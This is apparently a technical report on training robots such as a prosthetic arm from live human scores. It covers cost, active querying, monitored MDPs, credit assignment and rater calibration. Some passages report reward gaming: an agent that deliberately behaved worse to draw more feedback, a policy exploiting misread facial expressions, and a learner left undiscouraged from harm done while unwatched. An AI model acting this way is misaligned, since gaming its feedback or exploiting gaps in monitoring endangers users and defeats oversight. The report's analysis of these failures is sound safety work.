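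Pretraining also makes harmful behaviour harder to catch, because it leaves fewer actions for people to score. Suppose the pretrained arm swings at its user's face once in 50,000 reaches on average and needs only 10,000 more reaches of training. There is an 82% chance that it never does so while anyone is scoring it. The arm can learn the task from those 10,000 reaches, but people may never judge the dangerous behaviour that was their reason for using a human scorer.

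Newer learning methods also get more out of each judgement. Many store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so one score can contribute to many updates. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used such a method to train agents that steer by images, with ten minutes of live human scoring per agent. This is far less than 926 hours, although the tasks were different and the agents also received a programmed reward. One drawback of reusing old scores is that a trainer who has since raised their standards might no longer give them.

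For language models, pretraining has reduced the number of attempts needed, but each judgement takes longer. A hypothetical training run with 500 updates, each based on 256 answers, needs 128,000 judgements, far fewer than a million. At 7.2 seconds each, they would take 256 hours. But nobody can judge a 300-word answer that quickly, and at 75 seconds each they would take about 2,670 hours.

Direct human reward is even harder to use for tasks that last for hours. Suppose a software agent works for four hours on each assignment and a specialist needs 30 minutes to review the record. Reviewing 2,000 assignments then takes 1,000 hours of specialist time, whereas an onlooker could rate 2,000 reaches in four hours. Each review also yields only one score for thousands of actions, so it gives little information about which actions deserved credit or blame.

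Splitting long work into short pieces can reduce the time each judgement takes. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so they chose the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole runs. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

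Judging clips separately works only when the harm is visible within a single clip. If an agent copies a password in its first hour and sends it to a stranger in its third, each clip may look harmless. Someone has to review the whole assignment, and the budget should include their time.

### Paying only for answers that matter

People need not score everything if the learner can pick out the moments when a score would be most useful. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that sees its reward only when it pays a fixed query cost, $c$. The reward still counts when the learner does not look. In the simplest version, the learner chooses among the same few actions $n$ times, and the aim is to minimise

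$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\big)\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. The sum therefore adds what the learner loses by choosing badly to what it spends on asking.

The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop permanently. If the learner skips a query, it has the same information in the next round but one fewer round to use the answer, so a query that was not worth making before is still not worth making.

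Learning is slower when the learner loses something for every score it requests. Its worst-case regret then grows as $n^{2/3}$, rather than as the square root of $n$ in an ordinary problem of this kind. For a million rounds, those quantities are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference comes from actions that are nearly equally good. An ordinary learner loses almost nothing by trying each of them many times, but this learner loses at least $c$ every time it requests a score.

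To decide when to stop, Krueger and colleagues compare the cost of changing the learner's mind with the cost of being wrong. The learner keeps asking as long as

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected loss from committing to the current favourite}),$$

where $\hat m$ is a rough estimate of how many more scores it would take to overturn the favourite, and α is a setting that makes the learner more or less eager to ask. Suppose the arm has two ways of extending, the trainer has scored each nine times as good (1) or bad (0), and their averages differ by 0.2. The paper's formula gives $\hat m = 2 \times (10 \times 0.2)^2 = 8$. If a query costs 0.5, overturning the favourite would cost about 4. With 1,000 reaches to go and an expected loss of 0.01 per reach, committing now would cost 10, so with α = 1 the arm asks again. With 300 reaches to go it would cost 3, and the arm stops asking.

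In simulations over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that a learner should never ask when the query cost is very high compared with the rewards at stake, and can always ask when it is very low. The learner therefore needs to choose its queries carefully only when the cost is between these extremes.

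In tasks with many situations, some scores are useless even when they are easy to get. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so scoring that position cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues suggest setting the number of queries for each situation and action in proportion to the value of knowing its reward and the number of episodes left, divided by the query cost. Their analysis assumes that the person answers immediately. They point out that this assumption fails when the learner acts much faster than a person can respond, which is the case for the prosthetic arm.

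Selective asking can be unsafe because the learner's own estimates determine which questions it asks. If it is confidently wrong about a dangerous movement, it won't ask about it. Christiano and colleagues had a related problem when they chose the clips on which three reward models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. It is therefore sensible to reserve some judgements for randomly chosen episodes and some for situations that a safety engineer has picked.

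### Learning while the supervisor is away

A person may also be unavailable for reasons that the learner can't fix by paying. A monitored Markov decision process describes this more general situation. It combines two processes that run side by side. The environment has its own states, actions and rewards, like any reinforcement learning task. The monitor, which might be a supervisor or a sensor, also has states and actions, and may charge for its use. At each step the learner acts in both, and the monitor either shows the true environment reward $r^E$ or leaves a blank, written ⊥. The learner has to maximise

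$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\big(r_t^E + r_t^M\big)\right],$$

where $r^M$ is the monitor's charge or payment. The hidden rewards count in full. If the supervisor goes home, a collision is just as bad as it was in the afternoon.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only if it asks someone to watch, and each request adds a penalty of 0.2. A programmer might record every unseen reward as zero.

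| Action | True total if watched | True total if unwatched | Recorded total if unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water a dry plant | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Water a wet plant | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Spill water on the floor | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

At a dry plant, watering while watched earns 0.8 and watering unwatched is recorded as 0, so the robot asks to be watched, although watering unwatched is really worth more. It never learns to work without the supervisor. In the experiment, the robot trained on zeros kept asking to be watched at every step. The second row is more worrying for a dangerous task, because doing damage unwatched is recorded the same way as doing nothing, so the recorded rewards don't discourage it.

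Recording a zero whenever people don't see an action can change the ranking of environment rewards, because people rarely see every action equally often. If they were equally likely to see every action, all the averages would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. But if people see an action worth 1 only 20% of the time and an action worth 0.5 for 80% of the time, the recorded averages are 0.2 and 0.4, so the worse action ranks higher. A crash worth −10 that people see 1% of the time averages only −0.1.

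Discarding the unwatched steps does not fully solve the problem either. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot learned this way, it asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned about watering only from watched steps. A robot that used a learned estimate of the reward for the unwatched steps quickly stopped asking for monitoring and reached the best policy.

That solution brings back a reward model. When there are few situations, the model can be a table of the average score people gave each action in each situation, with no predictions for cases nobody has scored. The plant-watering grid has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, so the researchers used a neural network, which also predicts rewards for unscored cases. This let the robot act well even in places where it could never see a reward. But in some cases the network extended rewards to situations where they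 didn't apply, and the robot behaved badly as a result. To address this, the researchers draw several plausible reward models and train the policy on the average of the few that rate it worst.

### What the guarantees promise

Learners usually explore optimistically, assuming that anything untried might be excellent until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show why this fails when a learner must give up some reward to see what its actions earn. In their example, a learner starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin close by and a large coin at the far right. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward. Both coins look equally promising, so the optimistic learner takes the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it doesn't see the coin's value,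 it learns nothing and makes the same choice again.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the pursuit of reward. Their learner counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. When the least-tried combination has fallen too far behind, the learner goes to try it, whatever reward it expects. They prove that this eventually leads to the best policy, provided the number of situations is finite, the learner can get from any situation to any other, every reward is visible under some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

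The method was tested on small grid tasks with different monitors, including one that revealed rewards at random, one that gave a penalty of 0.2 for each question, and one that made only one randomly chosen expert available at a time. It was the only method that found the best policy in the great majority of 100 runs for every combination of task and monitor.

However, a guarantee that only says "eventually" doesn't tell an engineer how many raters to hire, and the learner sometimes kept looking at rewards after it had found the best policy. The guarantee also depends on the learner trying everything. In one of the grids, it has to enter toxic clouds to find out that they carry a 10-point penalty. An engineer couldn't let a real robot arm test every movement near a person's face, and would have to block the dangerous actions first.

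Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first limit on how long such learning can take. With high probability, the number of steps on which their learner falls more than ε short of its target is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward that can be seen at all. With γ at 0.99, the term $(1-\gamma)^5$ alone multiplies the result by 10 billion, so no one should use this formula to plan a rota. It is more useful for showing how the need grows. If a supervisor looks in on one step in 20 instead of every step, the bound becomes 20 times larger, and the researchers show in a simpler setting that this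 dependence on ρ is close to unavoidable.

Their learner also handles rewards that nobody will ever see. It spends some episodes looking for unseen rewards. In the rest, it acts on what it knows and assumes that any reward it has never seen is as bad as possible. In one test, certain squares always carried a hidden penalty of 10 points. The new learner came to avoid them, but the method of Parisi and colleagues, which began with a random guess about their value, kept returning to them. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the new method did better on 43 and about as well on the other five. In a version of the test where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, telling the learner in advance how the monitor behaved cut the steps it needed by about 30%.

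For safety-critical work, the most valuable idea in this group of papers is to assume the worst about unseen behaviour. This can make a system too cautious, since it rates an excellent action that nobody has scored as low as a disastrous one. But a supervisor can correct this by scoring more behaviour, whereas a mistake caused by optimism may hurt someone before it can be corrected. All the evidence so far comes from simulated grids with programmed monitors, which don't make the errors that a dishonest, tired or mistaken person might.

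### Scoring live, then handing over to a model

People can also do all their scoring at the start and then leave. In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues asked 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithms to watch an agent learn and to move a mouse over a window to show how well it was doing. The position of the mouse gave a continuous score. The program added this score to whatever reward the task itself supplied:

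$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{task}}.$$

This phase used direct human reward while a separate neural network learned to predict the scores. After ten minutes the person stopped scoring, and the network supplied the scores for another ten minutes.

The agents learned three tasks. In a bowling game, they chose where to release the ball and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, they searched a maze they could only partly see, earning 10 points for the treasure and losing 1 for every step. In Hide-and-Seek, they chased a moving opponent through a maze. The human scores made little difference in bowling. In the two mazes, agents trained with human scores had success rates up to 30% higher than those trained with the same learning algorithm alone, and matched their performance in half the training time.

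GUIDE's agents also did better than an updated version of TAMER with the same amount of human time. Some of that advantage may come from the task reward, which GUIDE's agents could use along with the human scores, while TAMER learned only from the scores. Zhang and colleagues assessed the network that replaced the trainers by looking at examples of its predictions on new runs, which can't show how much of the later improvement the network caused.

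Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings from those 50 people and found that their scores drifted over time, so the same person could give nearly identical moments in a maze very different scores. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Some of the apparent inconsistency may also be good judgement, because the researchers compared snippets of only three images, while the trainers had watched everything that came before. Either way, a network trained to predict the raw scores learns from contradictory examples.

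One method compares each score only with others given at nearly the same time. A five-second window holds ten scores, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs, as in RLHF. Ten minutes of scoring gives about 1,200 scores, which produce thousands of comparisons without any extra human time.

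Another version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. Each model judges the pairs from everyone's recordings, and a final model learns from the averaged votes. Agents then continued training without people for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes.

The results depended on who did the scoring. With scores from only the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With scores from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting did best with either group, and in both mazes it outperformed a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. However, the final voting model for each maze uses ten minutes of scoring from each of 50 people, more than eight hours in total, which is worthwhile only if the same scores can train many agents.

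The risk of overoptimisation returns when a learned model takes over from the human scorers. In the Pref-GUIDE mazes, people scored the first 10 minutes of a 60-minute run, and a model scored the remaining 50. The model had learned from the agent's clumsy early behaviour, but it had to keep scoring the agent as it became more skilled. The games' own programmed rewards still counted, which limited the risk, but a dangerous task may have no programmed reward to do this.

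Human feedback can stop too soon. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on endlessly. In their main experiments, people kept answering questions throughout training, at a falling rate. On Atari, the planned rate halved after 5 million frames and fell to about one-eleventh of its starting value by 50 million. Tapering takes more human time than stopping once the reward model takes over, but it lets someone notice when the policy starts doing something new. In safety-critical training, people should still be supervising when the reward model first takes over.

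### Where the labour pays for itself

Whether the labour is worth buying depends on how much harm it prevents. Direct human reward breaks even when

$$w\,(H_{\text{direct}} - H_{\text{model}}) = U\,(p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{direct}})\,L.$$

The left side is the extra labour cost, which is the hourly wage $w$ times the additional hours. On the right, $U$ is the number of times people will use the finished system, each $p$ is the chance of an accident per use under the corresponding kind of training, and $L$ is the cost of an accident.

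The numbers in this example are invented. A powered arm needs 20,000 training reaches, and three people each score all of them at 500 an hour, for a total of 120 hours of work. Collecting comparisons for a reward model would take 10 hours, so at $50 an hour, direct human reward costs an extra $5,500. Users will then make a million reaches with the arm. Suppose an arm trained with a reward model injures someone 3 times in 10 million reaches, an arm trained on direct scores does so once, and each injury costs $100,000. Over the million reaches, direct scoring would prevent 0.2 injuries on average, saving $20,000.

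| Hypothetical case | Extra labour | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $5,500 | $20,000 |
| Training needs a million reaches | $299,500 | $20,000 |
| A million reaches, and an injury costs $5 million | $299,500 | $1,000,000 |
| As above at first, but direct scoring only lowers the rate from 3 to 2.9 in 10 million | $5,500 | $1,000 |

The last row shows where such a calculation is weakest. The engineer can measure the pace of scoring and look up wages, but she can't readily measure the difference between two tiny accident rates. By the rule of three, she would need 10 million reaches without an injury just to confirm that the rate is no more than 3 in 10 million.

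She can instead work out how many injuries the training must prevent to justify its cost. In the original case, $5,500 of labour pays for itself if it prevents one $100,000 injury in every 18 million reaches. She can then ask whether an accident that people would catch and the reward model would miss, such as the swing towards the face, would otherwise happen at least that often. But if a cheap limit on speed and force would prevent the same injury, she should count only the accidents that the limit would let through when she values the trainers' work.

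## Setting up the way rewards are given

Paying people to score behaviour for hours is worthwhile only if the program applies each score to the behaviour the rater meant to judge. Before training starts, an engineer therefore has to decide what raters see, how much behaviour each score covers, which scale raters use, what the program does when a rater gives no score, and how it matches late scores to earlier actions.

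### What the rater sees

Raters can only penalize collisions they can see. A second camera might have shown that the robotic hand only appeared to grasp its object. For a powered arm, raters need a clear view of the hand, the user's face and anything the arm could hit.

Raters also need to know what to look for. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave raters a guide to good and bad behaviour, showed them clips of success and failure, and let them practise first. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER to learn from screen images. Each trainer played two games of Atari bowling and practised for ten minutes on a learning agent, which the experimenters then reset so the practice scores had no lasting effect. Clips of failure matter most in a dangerous task, since new raters may never have seen the accidents they are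 there to prevent.

The wording of the question may also keep people from reporting a problem. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot moved around them. A pop-up asked, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" The robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always sufficient in the literal sense, even when the robot came closer than people liked. Coroiu and colleagues suspect that this discouraged negative answers.

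Raters should not have another task while they are giving rewards. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) asked 13 people to control a simulated robot with muscle signals while pressing keys to reward or punish its arm movements. Whenever the target position changed, people concentrated on their muscles and gave noticeably less feedback. An arm is most likely to hit something while it is moving, so the person operating it shouldn't be its only rater.

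### How much behaviour each score covers

A score can cover a moment, a short segment or a whole episode. Warnell's trainers scored moments, pressing a key about once every 25 steps, or every 1.25 seconds. The raters in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data* compared two-second clips and could rewatch them as often as they liked. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored a simulated robot's complete attempts to press a button, and about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy.

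Scoring whole episodes avoids the problem of reaction time, but one score can't show which of the 400 five-millisecond actions in a two-second reach mattered. The rater also has to fit everything into one number, even if the arm swings past the user's face and then puts a cup down perfectly. Live scores point to roughly the right moment, but they arrive late. With recorded behaviour, the rater can avoid both problems by pausing the recording and marking where the dangerous movement starts and ends, though this is slower.

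### Choosing a scale

Two buttons are quick to use but can't show how good or bad something is. Poole and Lee describe two ways round this. The program can add up repeated presses, or the engineer can give the buttons different values, though the right values depend on the task and are hard to choose. Mathewson and Pilarski used +1 and −0.5 to keep the human scores in proportion to a programmed reward.

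Zhang and colleagues preferred a continuous scale because choosing the right button can distract a trainer and buttons leave out the values in between. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), robots learned better when people used a slider to show how much they preferred one movement to another than when they only chose one. However, people found choosing slightly easier and did not find the slider more expressive. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people asked for numerical rewards usually give values that are not optimal for learning. A finer scale is therefore useful only if raters can use it consistently.

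For dangerous tasks, the trainer should have a separate button for harm, with a penalty larger than all the positive reward possible in one episode. Otherwise, if the trainer presses +1 ten times for smooth movement and −1 once because the robot arm struck the user, the episode still totals +9.

Recording how sure the rater is can also help. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, asked for advice on a scale from −2 to +2 and split each opinion into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. The probability that the advice is right is $b + au$, where $a$ is the probability before anyone gave an opinion. With $b = 0.6$, $u = 0.3$ and $a = 0.5$, the probability is 0.75. Their advisers recommended places to go rather than scoring behaviour, but a rater who could not see a movement clearly could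 use the same method.

### What silence means

A trainer who presses no button may be content, undecided, tired or out of the room. The prosthetic arm's program treated this as a reward of zero, while Warnell and colleagues left unscored steps unlabeled. Recording zeros lowers the average reward for a movement that the trainer likes but seldom praises. Leaving those steps unlabeled avoids this, but it also discards cases where the trainer watched carefully and thought the movement deserved no reward.

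The simplest remedy is to have raters hold down a key while they are watching. When a rater gives no score, the system can then record a neutral score if the key is down and a missing one if it is up.

The program can also prompt people for a score. In the virtual workshop, 23 people could open the rating window whenever they liked, while the other 21 saw it after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. Prompting raised the average number of ratings per person from 5.2 to 9.2, with no clear increase in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. These figures suggest about 1.1 negative ratings per person without prompts and 0.6 with them.

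The volunteered ratings also corresponded more closely than the prompted ones to how safe people later said they had felt. The estimated difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The prompts arrived just after the robot had finished a job, which may have encouraged praise, and the robot did not learn from any of the ratings.

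When rating is voluntary, some people never do it. Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four people for this reason, but an engineer can't exclude people who work beside a robot and don't rate it. It makes sense to let raters score whenever they want and to add a few prompts at random times, away from the end of a task.

### Matching late scores to actions

People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so if a controller acts every 5 to 33 milliseconds, a reward arrives 6 to 160 actions late. Working out which earlier actions the reward refers to is called credit assignment.

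People often delay a reward beyond their reaction time because they wait to see what happens. Warnell's trainers usually waited until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were rewarding.

One solution is to spread each score over recent actions according to how likely each delay is. If an action lasts from $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the score arrives at $t_f$, Warnell and colleagues give the action the weight

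$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt,$$

where $f$ is the assumed distribution of delays. The weight is the probability that the person was responding to that action.

Suppose the arm reaches for a shelf, slows down, swings towards the user's face and stops. The trainer then presses −1, meaning to punish the swing. The table shows how four methods would divide the blame. The gamma distribution is $f(t) = (t/0.28^2)\,e^{-t/0.28}$, which peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. The uniform distribution treats every delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely.

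| Movement | Seconds before the press | Fixed offset of 0.5 s | Gamma | Uniform | Trace that halves every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the shelf | 4 to 2 | 0% | 1% | 54% | 6% |
| Slows down | 2 to 0.8 | 0% | 22% | 32% | 27% |
| Swings at the face | 0.8 to 0.2 | 100% | 62% | 14% | 43% |
| Stops | 0.2 to 0 | 0% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Under the gamma distribution, a 5-millisecond action half a second before the press gets about 0.5% of the blame, or a reward of −0.005. The arm's stop also gets some blame, although the trainer had no time to react to it. Over many presses, such errors partly cancel out because the swing keeps preceding the punishment while the movements around it vary.

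The fixed offset works here only because the trainer took half a second to react, as guessed. If the trainer had taken two seconds, the penalty would have been assigned to whatever the arm was doing 1.5 seconds after the swing. Zhang and colleagues chose offsets of two seconds for bowling and one second for their mazes after trying the tasks themselves. They argue that a constant delay is reasonable when people score continuously, but for each task they used the same offset for all 50 trainers. Trainers with faster reflexes tended to produce better agents in the hide-and-seek game, probably because their scores were matched more closely to the right actions.

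An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions. When a reward arrives, the learner adjusts everything still in the record, with the newest actions counting most. Traces can be far too short for human rewards. In Mathewson and Pilarski's system, which acted every 30 milliseconds, the policy's trace shrank to 30% of its size at each step and the critic's to 63%. After 0.3 seconds, only about 1% of the critic's trace remained and almost none of the policy's. In the same experiment, people took about 660 milliseconds just to move their muscles in response to the target arm, which followed a regular cycle.

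Mathewson and Pilarski therefore also applied each score, with fading strength, to the steps after the key press, much as Pilarski and colleagues had done with a decaying reward signal. This works if the next few actions deserve the same score. But if the arm has already corrected itself, a late punishment penalizes the correction.

Warnell and colleagues compared two delay distributions by having nine people train bowling agents with the uniform distribution in the table and eight others with the gamma distribution. The uniform group's agents did better, probably because the uniform distribution assigns 54% of the credit to a throw made two to four seconds before the score, while the gamma distribution assigns less than 1%. For the swinging arm, the gamma distribution would be much better. The comparison covered one game and two small groups, so it supports fitting the distribution to the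 task rather than using a uniform one everywhere.

The exact length of the window may matter less when the delays are short. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) tested windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on a navigation task and found success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. With five runs per window and a standard deviation above 40 percentage points, these results can't show which window is best.

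Engineers also need to decide whether to use an action's weight to scale its score or to set how strongly the action affects learning. Warnell and colleagues keep the original score as the target for every action in the window and use the weight to set each action's effect on learning. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the score by the weight, so an action with a 14% share of a −1 gets a target of −0.14. When a learner adds up rewards, as the prosthetic arm does, the program should divide the score among the actions, because copying the full −1 to all 120 actions in the swing would turn one key press into a total punishment of −120.

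### The rater as a measuring instrument

A rater's feedback can be noisy, biased or slow, and it can drift over time. Researchers seldom check for these problems. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 human-robot studies and name one that evaluated the timing of feedback and two that evaluated its correctness. Jagodnik and colleagues did test how consistently people used the rating scale in their arm study.

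People give fewer scores as training goes on. In the largest study of this, by Li and colleagues, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, spent up to 15 minutes training agents to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. The number of scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Fatigue may explain some of this, but a rater also has less to correct once the agent plays well. Researchers can't separate the two causes from the scores alone, which is another reason to have a key that shows whether the rater is watching.

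Trainers' goals can also change. Li's trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns the most points. Many later tried to teach extras such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points, and the agents' scores fell. An engineer who saw only the scores might wrongly blame careless rating.

Some ways of keeping raters active are unsafe, and shorter shifts are a better solution. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knox and others in which the agent deliberately behaved worse whenever feedback slowed down. People gave more feedback, but the agents performed worse. A powered arm that did this would create danger to get more feedback. In Li's own study, a leaderboard comparing the agents of friends and relatives improved the results, especially for the best trainers. But it ranked the agents by game score, and a similar display for a robot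 could encourage raters to reward speed over safety.

Raters also differ in how many scores they give. Mathewson and Pilarski saw two groups in sessions of about five minutes, people who gave more than 400 scores and people who gave fewer. The more active raters tended to get better results. If several people train the same policy, the program should not let the most active rater's scores determine what the policy learns.

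People can judge a task well without being skilled at it. Six of the nine trainers in Warnell's study produced agents that bowled better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found that people who did well on cognitive tests trained better agents, and that two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. Those skills suit mazes, but someone rating a surgical robot would also need to recognise an injury that a layperson would miss.

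Reference examples help raters stay consistent. The scoring screen in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency* showed four attempts the rater had already scored, two with a predicted total reward similar to that of the attempt being scored and two that followed a similar path. Raters could revise the old scores or skip an attempt they found hard to judge. But these examples can also make a rater repeat an early mistake, so an engineer should hide them when testing consistency.

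Agreement between raters is easy to overestimate. Suppose two people each give positive scores 93% of the time, as the prompted group did. They would agree on about 87% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agree 90% of the time, kappa is only about 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

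### A calibration procedure

An engineer can measure most of these faults with recorded episodes before anyone scores live behaviour.

1. Record 120 short episodes from different stages of training in simulation. Choose 60 that contain harmful behaviour, and have a safety engineer mark the moment each harm begins.
2. Show them in random order at normal speed, with the same screen and buttons as in training. Repeat 30 of them without telling the rater.
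3. Compare the two scores for each repeated episode. The standard deviation of the differences, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, estimates the noise in a single score.
4. Calculate kappa for each pair of raters, and discuss the episodes on which they disagree.
5. Count the harmful episodes that each rater missed. If a rater misses none of the 60, the engineer can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than about 5% of such cases.
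6. Measure the time from each marked moment to the key press, and use those times as the delay distribution.
7. Repeat a few episodes during every shift. If the scores drift or the rater starts missing harm, end the shift and review her recent scores.

Jagodnik's participants took 7.2 seconds per judgement, and at that rate the 150 showings take 18 minutes. The test probably overestimates how well raters spot harm, because people look harder for it when half the episodes contain it. The checks in the last step are more realistic if most of the episodes are harmless. None of these test scores should be used in training.

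### Reading faces and brain signals

If pressing keys is tiring, a program could try to get feedback from a person's reactions instead. Li and colleagues filmed their trainers' faces and trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a key press had been positive or negative. They tested it on people whose videos were not in the training data. Some trainers had heard that their expressions would also count as feedback, though only the key presses did, and some had a leaderboard.

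| Condition | Positive scores misread | Negative scores misread | All scores misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Told that expressions count | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| Leaderboard | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| Both | 21% | 25% | 22% |

Guessing would misread about half of the expressions. The network did best when people exaggerated them, so the method takes more effort than it sounds. At a 22% error rate, a score of +1 reaches the policy as 0.56 on average, and at 34%, as 0.32. Even in the best condition, a quarter of the negative scores would have reached the policy as positive.

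Live use would be harder, because the network only had to classify moments when someone had pressed a key, and did not have to detect whether a smile was related to the agent. Li and colleagues did not test it live, but replayed the recorded games with the network's output in place of the key presses. In three conditions the agents learned only slightly better than from random scores. In the best condition they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every score was correctly identified as positive or negative.

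Brain signals arrive sooner than key presses. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response. Poole and Lee put its negative peak at 80 to 300 milliseconds and its positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. But they show the pattern as an average of 185 recordings from one person, while a learner would have to detect it in a single noisy recording. Surprise and attention also produce a large peak at about 300 milliseconds, so the learner might mistake an unexpected good movement for a bad one. Anyone who uses such a signal should measure its error rate for each wearer.

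Both methods reintroduce a learned model between the person and the policy. It isn't a reward model in the usual sense, because a person still has to watch the behaviour, but its output is the reward that the policy learns to increase. A policy could earn reward for movements that make people grimace if the model misclassifies the grimace as a smile, even though no one pressed a key to approve those movements. In a safety-critical task, it is wiser to use these signals to check whether the rater is tired or distracted, and to let only deliberate scores change the policy.

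### What to log

Li and colleagues recorded what the agent observed, its actions, when each action ended, every human reward and its time, the game score, and video of the trainer. A safety review needs somewhat more:

- The version of the policy, its inputs, and the start and end time of every action.
- The video that the rater saw, including any delay in the feed.
- Every key press, with its time, its original value and the rater's identity, and whether the program asked for it.
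- The times when the rater was watching, taking a break or skipping episodes.
- Any later change to a score, alongside the original.
- The instructions and button values in use at the time, and the rater's latest calibration results.
- The delay distribution, and the share of each score that went to each action.
- Any programmed reward, kept separate from the human one.
- For faces or brain signals, the raw recording, the version of the model and its reading.

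All of these need a common clock, because a half-second error would assign the penalty to the arm's stop instead of its swing.

The log should also include a measure of danger that doesn't depend on the rater. Coroiu and colleagues used the inverse of the time to collision and took its highest value in the five seconds before each rating. If the arm is 1 metre from someone's face and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, a collision is two seconds away and the measure is 0.5. A reviewer can then search for moments when the measure was high but the rater gave praise or said nothing, and watch those first.

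## Turning a person's rewards into changes in behaviour

Even when a score is credited to the right action, the engineer has to decide how the learner should use it. Suppose the prosthetic arm extends slowly and the trainer presses +1. The program could treat the +1 as one of many rewards whose total the arm learns to maximise. It could record it as the grade this trainer gives to slow extensions. Or it could take it to mean that the movement was better than the arm's usual behaviour.

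Depending on this choice, the same press can make a movement more or less likely. If a reward model has learned from earlier presses to predict a 3 for slow extensions, a new +1 lowers the prediction and makes the movement less likely. If +1 means "better than usual", the press makes the movement more likely. If the arm adds up its rewards, the effect depends largely on what happens afterwards, since a slow extension that leads to many more presses earns a higher total than a quick one that finishes the task.

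### When praise gives a learner reason not to finish

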